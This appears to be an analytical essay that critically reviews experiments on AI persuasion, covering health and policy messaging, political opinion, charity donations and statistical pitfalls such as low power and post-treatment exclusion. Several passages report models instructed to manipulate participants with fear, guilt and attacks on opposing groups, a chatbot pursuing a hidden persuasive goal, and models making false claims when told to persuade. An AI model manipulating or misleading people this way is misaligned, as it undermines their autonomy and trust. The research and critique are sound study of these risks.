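In the health experiments, the cards carried invented reviews that the researchers presented as coming from focus groups. One for a sleeping tablet began "Out cold in 15 minutes!" The ordinary chatbot, which was instructed not to invent anything, was less persuasive than the reviews on one measure. Among people who already leaned towards the supplement presented to them or had no preference, 50% became much more convinced after the ordinary chat, compared with 58% after the reviews. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it dull to talk to. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5 on supplements,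 compared with 4.3 on policy, and found it more repetitive.

The reviews were also more effective than the other cards. They led 46% of people who preferred the other supplement to switch, whereas the policy cards led only 31% to switch sides. The chatbot's small advantage in health may therefore be due as much to the strength of the reviews as to the weakness of the chatbot. An agency couldn't use invented reviews, so the health results are a poor guide to how a chatbot would compare with an honest leaflet.

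The choice of charity may have reduced donations in every group. The campaign groups were fictional, so participants had never heard of them, and the researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. Someone who would give to Oxfam might reasonably refuse to give to Transit Forward. The donation was still incentive-compatible for anyone who believed the money would come out of their bonus, but we can't tell from the study how many people did. The petition also required less of people than the one in the experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, because they only had to say they were willing to sign anonymously.

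In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in these controlled experiments does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two, and conclude that results from one place may not apply in another. This is sensible, but the tests behind it combine people who read cards with people who chatted. So although Indian participants were, for instance, more likely to give money in the policy experiments, these tests don't show whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was larger in India than in Britain. To find out, the researchers would need to calculate that advantage separately in each country and compare the results.

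### Manipulative instructions added little to behaviour

The instructions to manipulate clearly changed what Gemini wrote. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the manipulative chatbot's replies contained at least one of eight tactics, compared with 8.8% of the ordinary chatbot's. Appeals to fear were among the most common in both. (Another language model did the counting. It agreed well with experts on clear examples, but much less well with ordinary readers on difficult ones.)

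The change in tactics made almost no difference to donations. Of the 1,193 people who had the manipulative chat, 175 gave, compared with 174 of the 1,192 who had the ordinary one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to +2.9 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. None of the other five actions differed significantly between the two chatbots, although all six estimates slightly favour the manipulative one.

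The effects on stated beliefs were less consistent. The manipulative chatbot strengthened preferences for a fund or a supplement more than the ordinary one did, and it got people to switch supplements more often (55% against 41%). There was no detectable difference in beliefs about policy.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people changed their minds less often in chats where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it cast doubt on other sources of information or attacked an opposing group. This is weak evidence about what works, because the study did not randomise individual tactics. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

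There is no sign that a chatbot told to be honest would raise much less for a charity than an unscrupulous one, which is modestly good news for charities. The results may be less reassuring to people worried about abuse, because the ordinary chatbot also had a hidden goal and was about as good at getting people to act.

### Holding the content constant

To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers have to compare a chat with a static message that makes the same arguments. Two studies of political opinions have come close to doing this and got different results.

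Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024 with 3,681 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about controversial topics in schools. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against whatever view the participant had started with, in one of four ways:

- It wrote a single generic message.
- It wrote a single message tailored to the participant's age, politics, religion and other details.
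- It argued with the participant over six turns.
- It held a six-turn motivational interview, the counselling style that the bowel cancer chatbot used.

Participants generally moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view, compared with a group that read or chatted about board games. Neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest, and in the immigration experiment it had no detectable effect.

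Argyle and colleagues checked whether the messages had similar content by summarizing the main argument of each in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily across the four approaches and differed mainly by political direction, as they should. This makes the effect of the approach much easier to isolate than in a comparison between a chat and a leaflet.

The model also received the participant's personal details in both kinds of conversation, so comparing the six-turn argument with the generic message tests conversation and tailoring together. Comparing it with the tailored message is a fairer test of conversation alone, and that showed no clear difference either.

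Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message. Their study led the petition researchers to test fact-heavy instructions. Some of the British participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and others discussed the issue with the same model. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after.

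| | Effect of the static message | Extra effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | +2.9 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | +3.6 points |

The static message still achieved about two thirds of what the conversation did.

### Is it the conversation or the information?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues argue that information is a large part of what makes these conversations persuasive. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, to listen first and argue later, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Listening first and appealing to moral values both did worse than the simple instruction.

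The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims. Instructions that produced more of these claims also produced more opinion change, with a correlation of 0.77, though the interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99). On average, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. Across all the models and instructions tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect.

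These figures come from comparing conversations with one another. They don't show that information accounts for the gap between conversation and static message, and a rough calculation suggests that it may not account for all of it. At 0.3 points per claim, GPT-4o's extra 2.9 points would require about ten more claims than the static message made:

2.9 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 10

The average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims. The best models made more, and some exceeded 25 when told to use facts, so the calculation doesn't rule out information as the whole explanation. But spending time on the issue, or having one's own objections answered, may well matter too.

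The evidence linking claims to persuasion is also weaker than the evidence for the effect of the instructions, because the researchers randomised the instructions, which change a model's tone and structure as well as its number of facts. For example, a model told to listen first gives fewer facts and also spends several turns asking questions.

Petition signing seems to follow a different pattern, since fact-heavy conversations were the least effective of eight strategies at producing signatures. Findings about information and opinion therefore don't necessarily apply to donations.

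Fact-checkers and a search-enabled model rated 81% of these claims as accurate overall, but the share fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to be informative. For one version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make facts up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

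A health agency can check a leaflet once before printing a million copies, but a chatbot makes new claims in every conversation. If the chatbot's advantage depends on making many claims, and a fifth or more of them are wrong, the leaflet may be the better choice even when it influences fewer people.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with those of smaller studies, citing the one by Argyle and colleagues, but the difference may be smaller than it looks.

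| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Immigration and schools | 707 issues |
| Participants' starting views | Opposed or neutral | Any |
| Conversation | Six turns, a few minutes at most | Two to ten turns, about nine minutes on average |
| Models in the comparison | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Gain from conversation | None detected | 2.9 and 3.6 points |

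Some of the difference between the British and American results could be statistical. In the British study, conversation was roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than the static message. In the American experiments, where messages moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, the same proportional advantage would be about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably detect differences of 1 to 1.5 points, so they could have missed an advantage at the lower end of that range. But their estimates didn't tend to favour conversation, and in some cases the single messages did better.

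The length of the conversations probably matters more. Participants in both studies exchanged a similar number of turns, but the British participants spent much longer on them, and longer replies leave more room for facts. Argyle and colleagues also told the model to imitate how ordinary citizens argue, while in an eighth of the British conversations the model had instructions to present as much evidence as possible.

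The motivational interviews fit this explanation. The model had instructions not to introduce new arguments, so participants got almost no new information, and their opinions changed least. This suggests that conversation alone isn't enough to change a political opinion. Bowel cancer screening may be different, since the chatbot in that trial did about as well as the AI-written pamphlet, perhaps because people already have their own reasons for wanting to avoid cancer.

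The studies also covered different issues. Most Americans have heard the arguments about immigration many times, while few Britons can have heard much about all 707 issues in the British study. A new fact has more effect on someone who knows little. But the participants' starting views make the difference in results harder to explain. In the British study, people who began by disagreeing with the model moved 15 points, compared with an average of 9. By that standard, the American participants should have moved a lot, because nearly all of them started out opposed or neutral.

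Neither study measured an action that required people to give up anything, such as time or money. Argyle and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for a candidate with the opposing view, and the four approaches ranked in about the same order as they did on opinions.

### What pooling the studies can and can't add

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found almost no average difference between models and human writers, but results varied considerably across studies. About 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The meta-analysis included format, meaning conversation or fixed text, as a possible explanation for the variation.

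When the researchers tested format, model and subject matter one at a time, none explained these differences to a statistically significant degree. Together, the three explained 82% of the variation between studies, but that analysis used only 12 estimates, from seven studies. With three groups of models, three subject areas and two formats, it has to fit at least six numbers to those 12 estimates, and it can match them closely even if few of the patterns are real.

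The conversations also tended to use newer models than the single messages. All five estimates from conversations involved GPT-4 or Claude, while five of the seven from single messages involved the older GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. If conversations had shown larger effects, better models could have been the reason.

Each study compared a model with people, so even a perfect version of this analysis could show only whether models do better against humans in conversation than in fixed text, not whether conversation itself is more persuasive. If conversation made a model and a human debater both twice as persuasive, that gain would not show up as an advantage for AI. Only one of the 12 estimates concerned behaviour, and none compared an AI conversation with a factual text.

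### Designing a cleaner test

The simplest way to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of content is to pair participants. One chats with the model, and the other reads what the model wrote in that chat as a fixed text. Both see the same facts in the same order, but only the first can ask questions and get answers. If the chat produces more donations than the text, the difference comes from taking part in the conversation. If the two do equally well, a charity could edit its best conversations into a leaflet instead of running a chatbot.

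Reading half of somebody else's conversation can be confusing, because the replies answer objections the reader never made. Researchers could measure the effect of this format by comparing people who read the raw replies with a group that reads the same claims rewritten as an ordinary page. Adding a group that reads the facts without any advocacy would show whether persuasive intent has any effect beyond that of the facts.

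To measure the effect of conversation itself, the researchers should also set the same minimum time for every group and report how long people actually stayed.

The action should be the same for every participant, whatever their final opinion. Using a real charity and transferring real money would also remove the doubt about whether participants believed the invented groups were real. Researchers have compared dialogue with static text this way, using donations to a malaria charity.

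## Testing AI appeals for charity with real money

Researchers have used two tasks to measure donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. In a keep-or-give task, people get some money and decide how much of it to give away, which shows whether a message makes them give more. In a splitting task, all the money goes to charity and people decide only how to divide it between the foundation and another charity, which shows whether a message changes where they give.

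### More giving or redirected giving

Economists call the keep-or-give task a dictator game, because one person decides alone how to divide the money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to divide a £97 prize they might win in a lottery between themselves and the foundation. Donations did not detectably differ between those who had consulted ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. Parents in the climate letters experiment played a version in which they either kept or donated the full 50 cents.

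A splitting task measures how an appeal shifts money between charities. In a hypothetical example, a person might give 70 cents of $1 to a local animal shelter and 30 cents to the foundation, then change the split to 56 and 44 cents after reading an appeal for the foundation. The foundation gains 14 cents, the shelter loses 14 cents, and the person is no poorer. In a keep-or-give task, the same 14 cents would have come from money the person could have kept, and no other charity would have lost anything.

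The foundation's fundraisers would be equally happy with either result. To someone who wants people to be more generous, the redirected 14 cents are worth nothing. For a donor who wants to do as much good as possible, their value depends on how the two charities compare:

value of a redirected dollar ÷ value of a new dollar = 1 − (good done per dollar at the old charity ÷ good done per dollar at the new one)

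If the new charity does ten times as much good per dollar as the old one, redirecting a dollar to it adds 90% as much good as donating an extra dollar to it. If it does twice as much good per dollar, redirecting adds 50% as much, and if the charities are equally effective, it adds nothing.

Effects from the two tasks are hard to compare. Participants give up none of their own money when they move it between charities, so an appeal may well shift more cents in a splitting task. Moving money this way is also an easy way to please the researchers. But people can be loyal to a charity that once helped a relative, and may be more reluctant to take money from it than to give up their own.

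If the task let people keep the dollar, give it to their favourite charity or give it to the foundation, researchers could see how much of the foundation's gain was new giving and how much would otherwise have gone to the favourite charity.

### Dividing a dollar between a favourite charity and malaria nets

White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, used the splitting task in a preregistered experiment with about 1,950 Americans. Participants divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, once before and once after one of three things:

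- a conversation with a model that argued for the foundation and adapted its case to the participant
- a static message, also AI-written, that argued for the foundation
- a control conversation, which was about an unrelated topic according to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*

A more recent account of the experiment, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports that the persuasive conversation raised donations to the foundation by 45.9% compared with the control conversation. The static message raised them by 28.7%.

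These are relative increases, so the number of cents depends on what the control group gave. If that was 30 cents, the readers of the static message gave about 39 cents and the people who chatted gave about 44. The direct comparison between the two AI messages doesn't depend on the control group's level:

1.459 ÷ 1.287 = 1.13

People who had the conversation gave the foundation about 13% more than people who read the static message. White and colleagues also report that the conversation did better.

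The static message achieved a little over 60% of the conversation's gain. In the British experiments on political opinions, where participants read a message or discussed the issue with the same model, the share was about two thirds. The outcomes are too different for the similar shares to mean much, but in both cases a fixed text achieved most of the conversation's gain, and a charity could put such a text on its website.

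The remaining advantage may not come from conversation itself, because the model also tailored its argument to each participant. A tailored static message would have been a closer comparison.

Nobody in the experiment read a neutral description of the foundation. Charity evaluators rate it as one of the most effective charities in the world, and a single sentence saying so might have shifted several cents to it without any argument. The 28.7% is therefore the combined effect of learning about the foundation and reading an argument for it.

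The conversation also changed people's moral attitudes to charitable giving. This is some evidence that participants accepted the argument and were not just moving a few cents to be polite, although they could have changed their answers about attitudes out of politeness too.

### Can evidence persuade donors?

Donors often choose charities that do much less good per dollar than others. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* hypothesizes that evidence can substantially change where people give if it is "sufficiently compelling". The paper argues against a common explanation that people give because of how they feel, so evidence about results makes little difference to them.

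If that is right, a persuasive message could share most of its sentences with a factual one. An appeal for mosquito nets could consist entirely of true statements about what nets cost and how many deaths they prevent, followed by a request for money. It would differ from a factual text because the writer would have picked the statements that favour nets, left out the doubts and asked for a donation.

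The results fit the hypothesis, since two messages that argued from evidence both shifted donations to the more effective charity. But the experiment randomised whole messages rather than the evidence in them, so other content might have caused part of the shift. A model arguing for malaria nets can also describe a sick child, compliment the donor on caring or appeal to fairness. Researchers could test this by having a model write appeals of the same length, with the same request, and include evidence of effectiveness in only half of them.

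Evidence is probably most likely to affect donations in the splitting task, because someone choosing between two charities can obviously use the information that one does more good. In a keep-or-give task, people have to weigh the same information against their wish to keep the dollar. In the petition experiments, where acting also had a personal downside, facts about the issue worked least well.

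The phrase "sufficiently compelling" also makes the claim hard to refute, because if an appeal full of evidence fails, one can always say the evidence wasn't compelling enough. Researchers could test the claim by having other people rate in advance how compelling each piece of evidence is, then checking whether the higher-rated pieces increase donations more.

### Ten cents and six social media posts

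A charity that appeals to thousands of people on social media usually has only a few lines and no chance to reply. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested whether an AI model writes these appeals better than people do. Participants saw six mock Twitter posts on one page, each asking for money for a different American cancer research charity. They could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

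GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three, all within 280 characters. In Study 1 the human writers were 16 students trained in the behavioural sciences. In Study 2 they were 164 Americans recruited online, with a $10 prize for each of the ten most effective posts. The AI-written posts were the same in both studies.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 658 | 642 |
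| Share who gave anything | 89.8% | 77.3% |
| Average share of the bonus given to each AI-written post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Average share given to each human-written post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| AI advantage per post | 0.15 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Share of a donor's total that went to AI-written posts | 52.7% | 55.3% |

The AI advantage was statistically significant in both studies, but small. Shown to 1,000 people with a 10-cent bonus each, an AI-written post in Study 1 would raise about $14.20 and a human-written post about $12.70. The AI-written posts did 12% better in Study 1 and 27% better in Study 2. The gap was wider in Study 2 mostly because the human posts were weaker. They were also shorter, averaging 30 words to the model's 36.

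Participants could keep their bonus, but everyone saw posts by both AI and human writers, so the posts competed for the same 10 cents. A cent given to an AI-written post might otherwise have gone to a human-written one. The researchers confirmed that neither the limited budget nor the order of the posts explained the preference for AI-written ones. But the design can't show whether a page with only AI-written posts would raise more in total than a page with only human-written ones. If every charity switched to the same model, the advantage might disappear.

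The comparison also gives little evidence about professional fundraisers, because none of the human writers was one. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that AI-written and human-written fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the letters disclosed the use of AI. This finding and the meta-analysis that found almost no average difference between models and people suggest that a charity with a competent writer shouldn't expect to raise much more just by having AI write its appeals instead.

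### The cost of getting the reader wrong

Each participant in those studies saw personalised, generic and falsely personalised posts. The personalised ones were written for the participant's age group, gender, politics and level of religious belief. The falsely personalised ones were written for someone quite different, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

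In Study 1, correct personalisation did not detectably increase donations compared with a generic post, but false personalisation reduced them by an estimated 0.14 cents or so per post, almost exactly the size of the AI advantage. Among people who gave something, correctly personalised posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the money than falsely personalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3). This evidence is fairly weak because the overall test of personalisation in that analysis was not quite significant.

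Study 2 gave a different result. Personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, about a quarter of a cent more per post than generic posts, which received 11.1%. Falsely personalised posts received 11.0%, almost the same as generic ones. Personalised posts probably did better partly because the human writers in Study 2 wrote for people like themselves, while those in Study 1 wrote for many different groups. But that can't explain any change in the effect of the AI-written posts, which were identical in the two studies.

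Based on Study 1, a charity should send everyone a generic post, because personalisation carries a risk and has no detectable benefit, but based on Study 2, it should personalise even if its records contain many errors. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* recommends generic appeals whenever the data are unreliable, which is cautious, but the donations in Study 2 don't support it.

The paper also suggests that false personalisation harms AI-written posts more than human-written ones. Readers' ratings fit this in both studies. They rated AI-written posts less persuasive when the posts targeted the wrong kind of person, while their ratings of human-written posts hardly changed. Donations didn't show this pattern. In Study 1, false personalisation had about the same effect on giving whether AI or a human had written the post.

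### Professional fundraisers against a model

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) chose much stronger human opponents in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. Its canvassing team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, about £36.50 per donor. The canvassers earned £140 an hour in the experiment and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

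Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with a model. The persuasive conversations had a median length of ten minutes. Afterwards, everyone could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest, so any increase in donations was new money for charity.

The researchers revised the paper later in 2026 under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and the estimates changed somewhat.

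| Average donation per person | June version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AI compared with the neutral chat | +17.2p | +21.3p |
| Canvassers compared with the neutral chat | +6.4p | +6.6p |
| AI compared with canvassers | +10.8p | +14.7p |

The June version described AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised estimates make it more than three times. That ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. In the June version, the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0p to 12.8p. The ratio is calculated by dividing by that effect, which could be close to zero, so it could be almost anything above one. The interval for the gap between AI and the canvassers ran from 6.4p to 15.1p, which leaves little doubt that the AI raised more.

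The ratio compares only the extra money that each kind of conversation produced, not total donations. If people gave 25p on average after the neutral chat, then on the June estimates they would have given about 31p after talking to a canvasser and 42p after talking to the AI. The AI's total would be about a third higher than the canvasser's, not three times as high.

The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts. In the June version, the share of participants who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers (2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher (10.0 to 15.8). Nobody could give more than £1, so six extra donors per hundred people could add at most 6p per person, and larger gifts must account for a good part of the 10.8p gap. The comparison of gift sizes is less reliable than the comparison of averages across all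 participants, because it includes only donors, and the AI's donors may have differed from the canvassers'. For instance, if the AI persuaded some reluctant people to give just a few pence, the comparison would understate its effect on everyone else.

The text format put the canvassers at a disadvantage because they normally work by talking to people. Here they had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while the other person was replying. In the same team's experiments on policy opinions, the AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. The Save the Children experiment didn't test an AI with those limits, so it's unclear how much of the 10.8p came from the amount the AI wrote. The result might be quite different on a doorstep, where people can see and hear the canvasser.

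### What participants noticed about the conversations

The model's only instruction about how to persuade was to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, a strategy labelled "information on impact" in the petition experiments. The result is further evidence that factual appeals can work, this time when giving costs the donor money.

To learn what had influenced people, the researchers asked participants to rate their conversation partner on 14 statements, two for each of seven possible mechanisms. The mechanisms were the same as the petition strategies, excluding the combined one.

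Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms. The two largest gaps were for helping people plan how and when to act (15.0 percentage points) and leading them step by step towards a commitment (12.6 points), neither of which the AI had been told to do. The third largest was for information on impact (10.3 points).

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI was better at a broad range of techniques. They may be right, because a model that explains what a donation achieves can easily go on to help someone decide how much to give. But participants also found the AI more empathetic, more enjoyable and better at arguing. When one partner scores higher on every item, part of the difference may reflect a general good impression that raises all the ratings. People who have decided to give may also remember the conversation as more convincing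 than it was.

The ratings therefore can't show which technique raised the money. Finding out would require giving different models different instructions, as in the petition study, and counting donations.

### Which comparisons include a factual text

| AI message | Alternative | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or static appeal for malaria nets | Unrelated conversation | Whether AI advocacy redirects money |
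| Conversation about malaria nets | Static AI-written appeal | Which form of advocacy redirects more |
| AI-written posts for cancer charities | Human-written posts | Which writer receives more |
| Conversation about Save the Children | Neutral chat | Whether AI persuasion increases giving |
| Conversation about Save the Children | Conversation with a canvasser | Which persuader raises more |

None of these comparisons includes a factual text. Two show that AI advocacy has an effect compared with hearing nothing about the charity, and the other three rank persuaders or forms of persuasion against each other. A charity could use that ranking to choose between a model and a canvassing firm, but would learn almost nothing about whether it needs persuasion at all or could just publish its results clearly.

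Only one of the donation experiments, the climate letters study, compared AI messages with neutral statements, and its donation result was inconclusive. The cards in Google DeepMind's policy experiments contained arguments for one side.

A trial registered at the University of Bern comes close to making the missing comparison. In *Donations in the digital age*, Dadic and colleagues (2025) planned to have just over 500 people earn money by counting zeros and then decide how much of it to donate to a well-known charity. One group reads a page of frequently asked questions and enters an amount in a form. Another can ask a chatbot questions, and a third can ask a person in a live chat; both groups give their amount in the chat. All three groups go through the same steps, and the information in the form appears bit by bit, as it would in a conversation.

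The chatbot in the Bern trial answers questions and takes the donation, and its planned script contains no argument for giving. The trial can therefore test whether a conversation increases giving when the information stays much the same, but not whether a persuasive message increases it more than a factual one. The researchers expect people to give more in a chat because they care how they appear to the person or chatbot they are talking to.

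The trial can also reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.3 standard deviations. In Study 2 of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, the standard deviation of total donations was 42% of the bonus participants had earned. With that much variation, the chatbot would have to raise donations by about 13% of the bonus for the trial to detect the effect, which is more than the AI's advantage over professional canvassers in the June estimates.

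## Reading a result of no difference

Parents who read letters from 2050 were not detectably more generous than parents who read a report. The letters may have worked no better than the report, or the experiment may have been too small to show that they did. "No significant difference" is consistent with both explanations, but a charity would want to act differently in each case. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them based the claim only on a result that was not statistically significant.

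Four ideas help tell the two explanations apart. The first is power, the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if there is a true effect of a given size. *How big a sample do I need?* gives the example of a study with 40% power, which would detect the effect in about four runs out of ten. The second is the smallest detectable effect, the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

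The smallest effect worth having is the smallest gain that would justify using the AI message. Researchers can't derive this number from statistics. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, says it depends on what matters to the people involved. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large or larger in either direction.

### Could the experiment have detected a useful gain in donations?

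The stranger's letters raised giving by an estimated 3 percentage points compared with the report, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 9. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its centre, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error:

(9 + 2) ÷ 3.92 = 2.8 pp

The smallest effect detectable with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of estimates to pass the mark. (That both numbers are 2.8 is a coincidence.)

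2.8 × 2.8 = 7.9 pp

The formula in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* needs only the group sizes and the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no choice when about half of people say yes. It gives nearly the same answer, and researchers can use it before they collect any data:

2.8 × 0.5 × √(1/659 + 1/515) = 0.082, or 8.2 pp

| True gain in donors | Chance that this experiment would detect it | People needed in each group for 80% power |
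|---|---|---|
| 3 pp | 19% | about 4,400 |
| 5 pp | 43% | about 1,600 |
| 8 pp | 81% | about 600 |
| 10 pp | 95% | about 400 |

The data rule out a gain of much more than 9 points, but they don't rule out a gain of 5. If the letters truly raised giving by 5 points, an experiment of this size would miss the effect more than half the time. A charity would value that gain, because it would mean 5,000 extra donors for every 100,000 parents, about 11% more than the report produced, and a model can write the letters for almost nothing.

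An estimate can be statistically significant even when it is below the smallest detectable effect. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains why. In the climate letters experiment, the smallest detectable effect is 7.9 points, but an estimate of 6 points would have been significant because it is more than 1.96 standard errors (5.5 points) from zero. The smallest detectable effect is mainly useful for planning. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain possible.

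To test for equivalence, Lakens recommends choosing a lower and an upper bound and testing whether the effect lies between them. The result counts as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the bounds. (It is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) For the stranger's letters, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 8 points. A charity that cares about a gain of 5 points can't conclude either that the letters and the report are equivalent or that they differ, an outcome Lakens calls undetermined. A charity that only cares about a gain of 10 points could treat the two as equivalent. Researchers should choose the bounds before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever bounds give the conclusion they prefer.

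Few studies of AI persuasion include an equivalence test. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) does, in a preregistered experiment with 1,500 people on whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes any practical difference. It also reports the smallest bounds at which equivalence would hold, which helps readers who would have chosen different bounds. The smallest bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For donations after the stranger's letters, it is about 8 points, so only someone indifferent to a change of 8 points could treat the letters and the report as interchangeable.

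### The result for policy support is more precise

The same calculations for support for the climate policies, on the scale from 1 to 7, give a much narrower range.

| Stranger's letters compared with the report | Donations | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | −2 to 9 pp | −0.20 to 0.18 points |
| Standard error | 2.8 pp | 0.10 points |
| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 7.9 pp | 0.27 points |
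| 90% interval | −1 to 8 pp | −0.17 to 0.15 points |

A gain of 0.18 points could come from, for example, fewer than one parent in five moving up a single step. Readers can fairly conclude that the letters didn't change opinion greatly, at least among the parents in the analysis. The child's letters gave a similar interval, centred slightly lower.

But a single message rarely moves policy opinions much. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, GPT-3's messages raised support by 1.8 to 3.6 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated text, or 0.11 to 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of that range lies inside the interval for the stranger's letters, and an advantage over a factual report would probably be even smaller. So the experiment with the stranger's letters could rule out an unusually large effect, but not one of ordinary size.

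### The parents missing from the analysis

These intervals allow for chance, but not for mistakes in who was compared with whom. The climate letters experiment had 2,422 eligible participants, but the researchers analysed only the 1,654 who opened both futures. That left 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the group with the stranger's letters and 480 in the group with the child's.

If the computer assigned about 807 parents to each group, 82% of those with the report opened both futures, compared with 64% and 59% of those with letters. Chance would produce groups this unequal less than once in a million times. The letters were longer than the report, so parents who finished one may not have wanted to read another. The researchers may also have deliberately assigned more parents to the report. The tables in the paper's appendix cover only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, so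 they don't show why the groups differ in size.

An invented example shows how the rule could mislead even if the letters had no effect. Suppose each group starts with 400 parents who worry about the climate and 400 who don't, and that 60% of the worried parents and 40% of the others donate no matter what they read.

| | Report | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Worried parents who open both futures | 360 of 400 | 340 of 400 |
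| Other parents who open both futures | 300 of 400 | 170 of 400 |
| Donors among those who open both | 336 of 660 (50.9%) | 272 of 510 (53.3%) |

The letters seem to raise giving by 2.4 points only because they put off more of the parents who were less likely to give. This apparent gain is nearly as large as the one the researchers estimated. If the letters put off the more generous parents instead, the same rule could hide a real gain.

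Preregistering the rule doesn't prevent this, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only as long as everyone stays in them.

The distortion can reverse a result. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) told some Americans that Donald Trump had named a judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The news lowered support for keeping the judge in her current post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who considered the judge close to their own politics, it appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. The news had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing it. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experiments in leading political science journals had selected participants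 or adjusted the results using something that was measured after the treatment and that the treatment could have affected.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, add that equal dropout isn't proof of safety either, since different kinds of people may leave each group. Nor is similarity on age or income. (In the climate letters experiment, the analysed groups differed detectably in the parents' age but not in seven other background characteristics, which is about what chance would produce.)

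Aronow and colleagues also explain how to calculate the range of effects that remains possible after such exclusions. A simple version can be worked out for the climate letters. It assumes that the groups were equal at the start and that every parent who would open both letters would also have opened both reports. The paper's table of donations has 660 parents in the report group and 514 with the stranger's letters. On these assumptions, 146 of the report readers would not have opened both letters, and nobody knows which ones. There were 306 donors in the report group. If all 146 were donors, the comparable report readers gave at a rate of:

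(306 − 146) ÷ 514 = 31%

If none of the 146 were donors, the rate was 306 ÷ 514, or 60%. The rate among the letter readers was 50%, so the letters' true effect could be anywhere from −10 to +19 points, before allowing for chance. Both extremes are implausible, because the 146 surely included both donors and non-donors. But a much smaller imbalance could still move the estimate by a few points, and the published interval does not include that uncertainty.

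Researchers can fix this by analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to, regardless of what they opened, as Sehgal and colleagues did in the HPV trial. The climate researchers have posted their raw data, so anyone could try this if the file includes the excluded parents and their answers. The result would estimate the effect of offering people the letters, which is what a charity would do.

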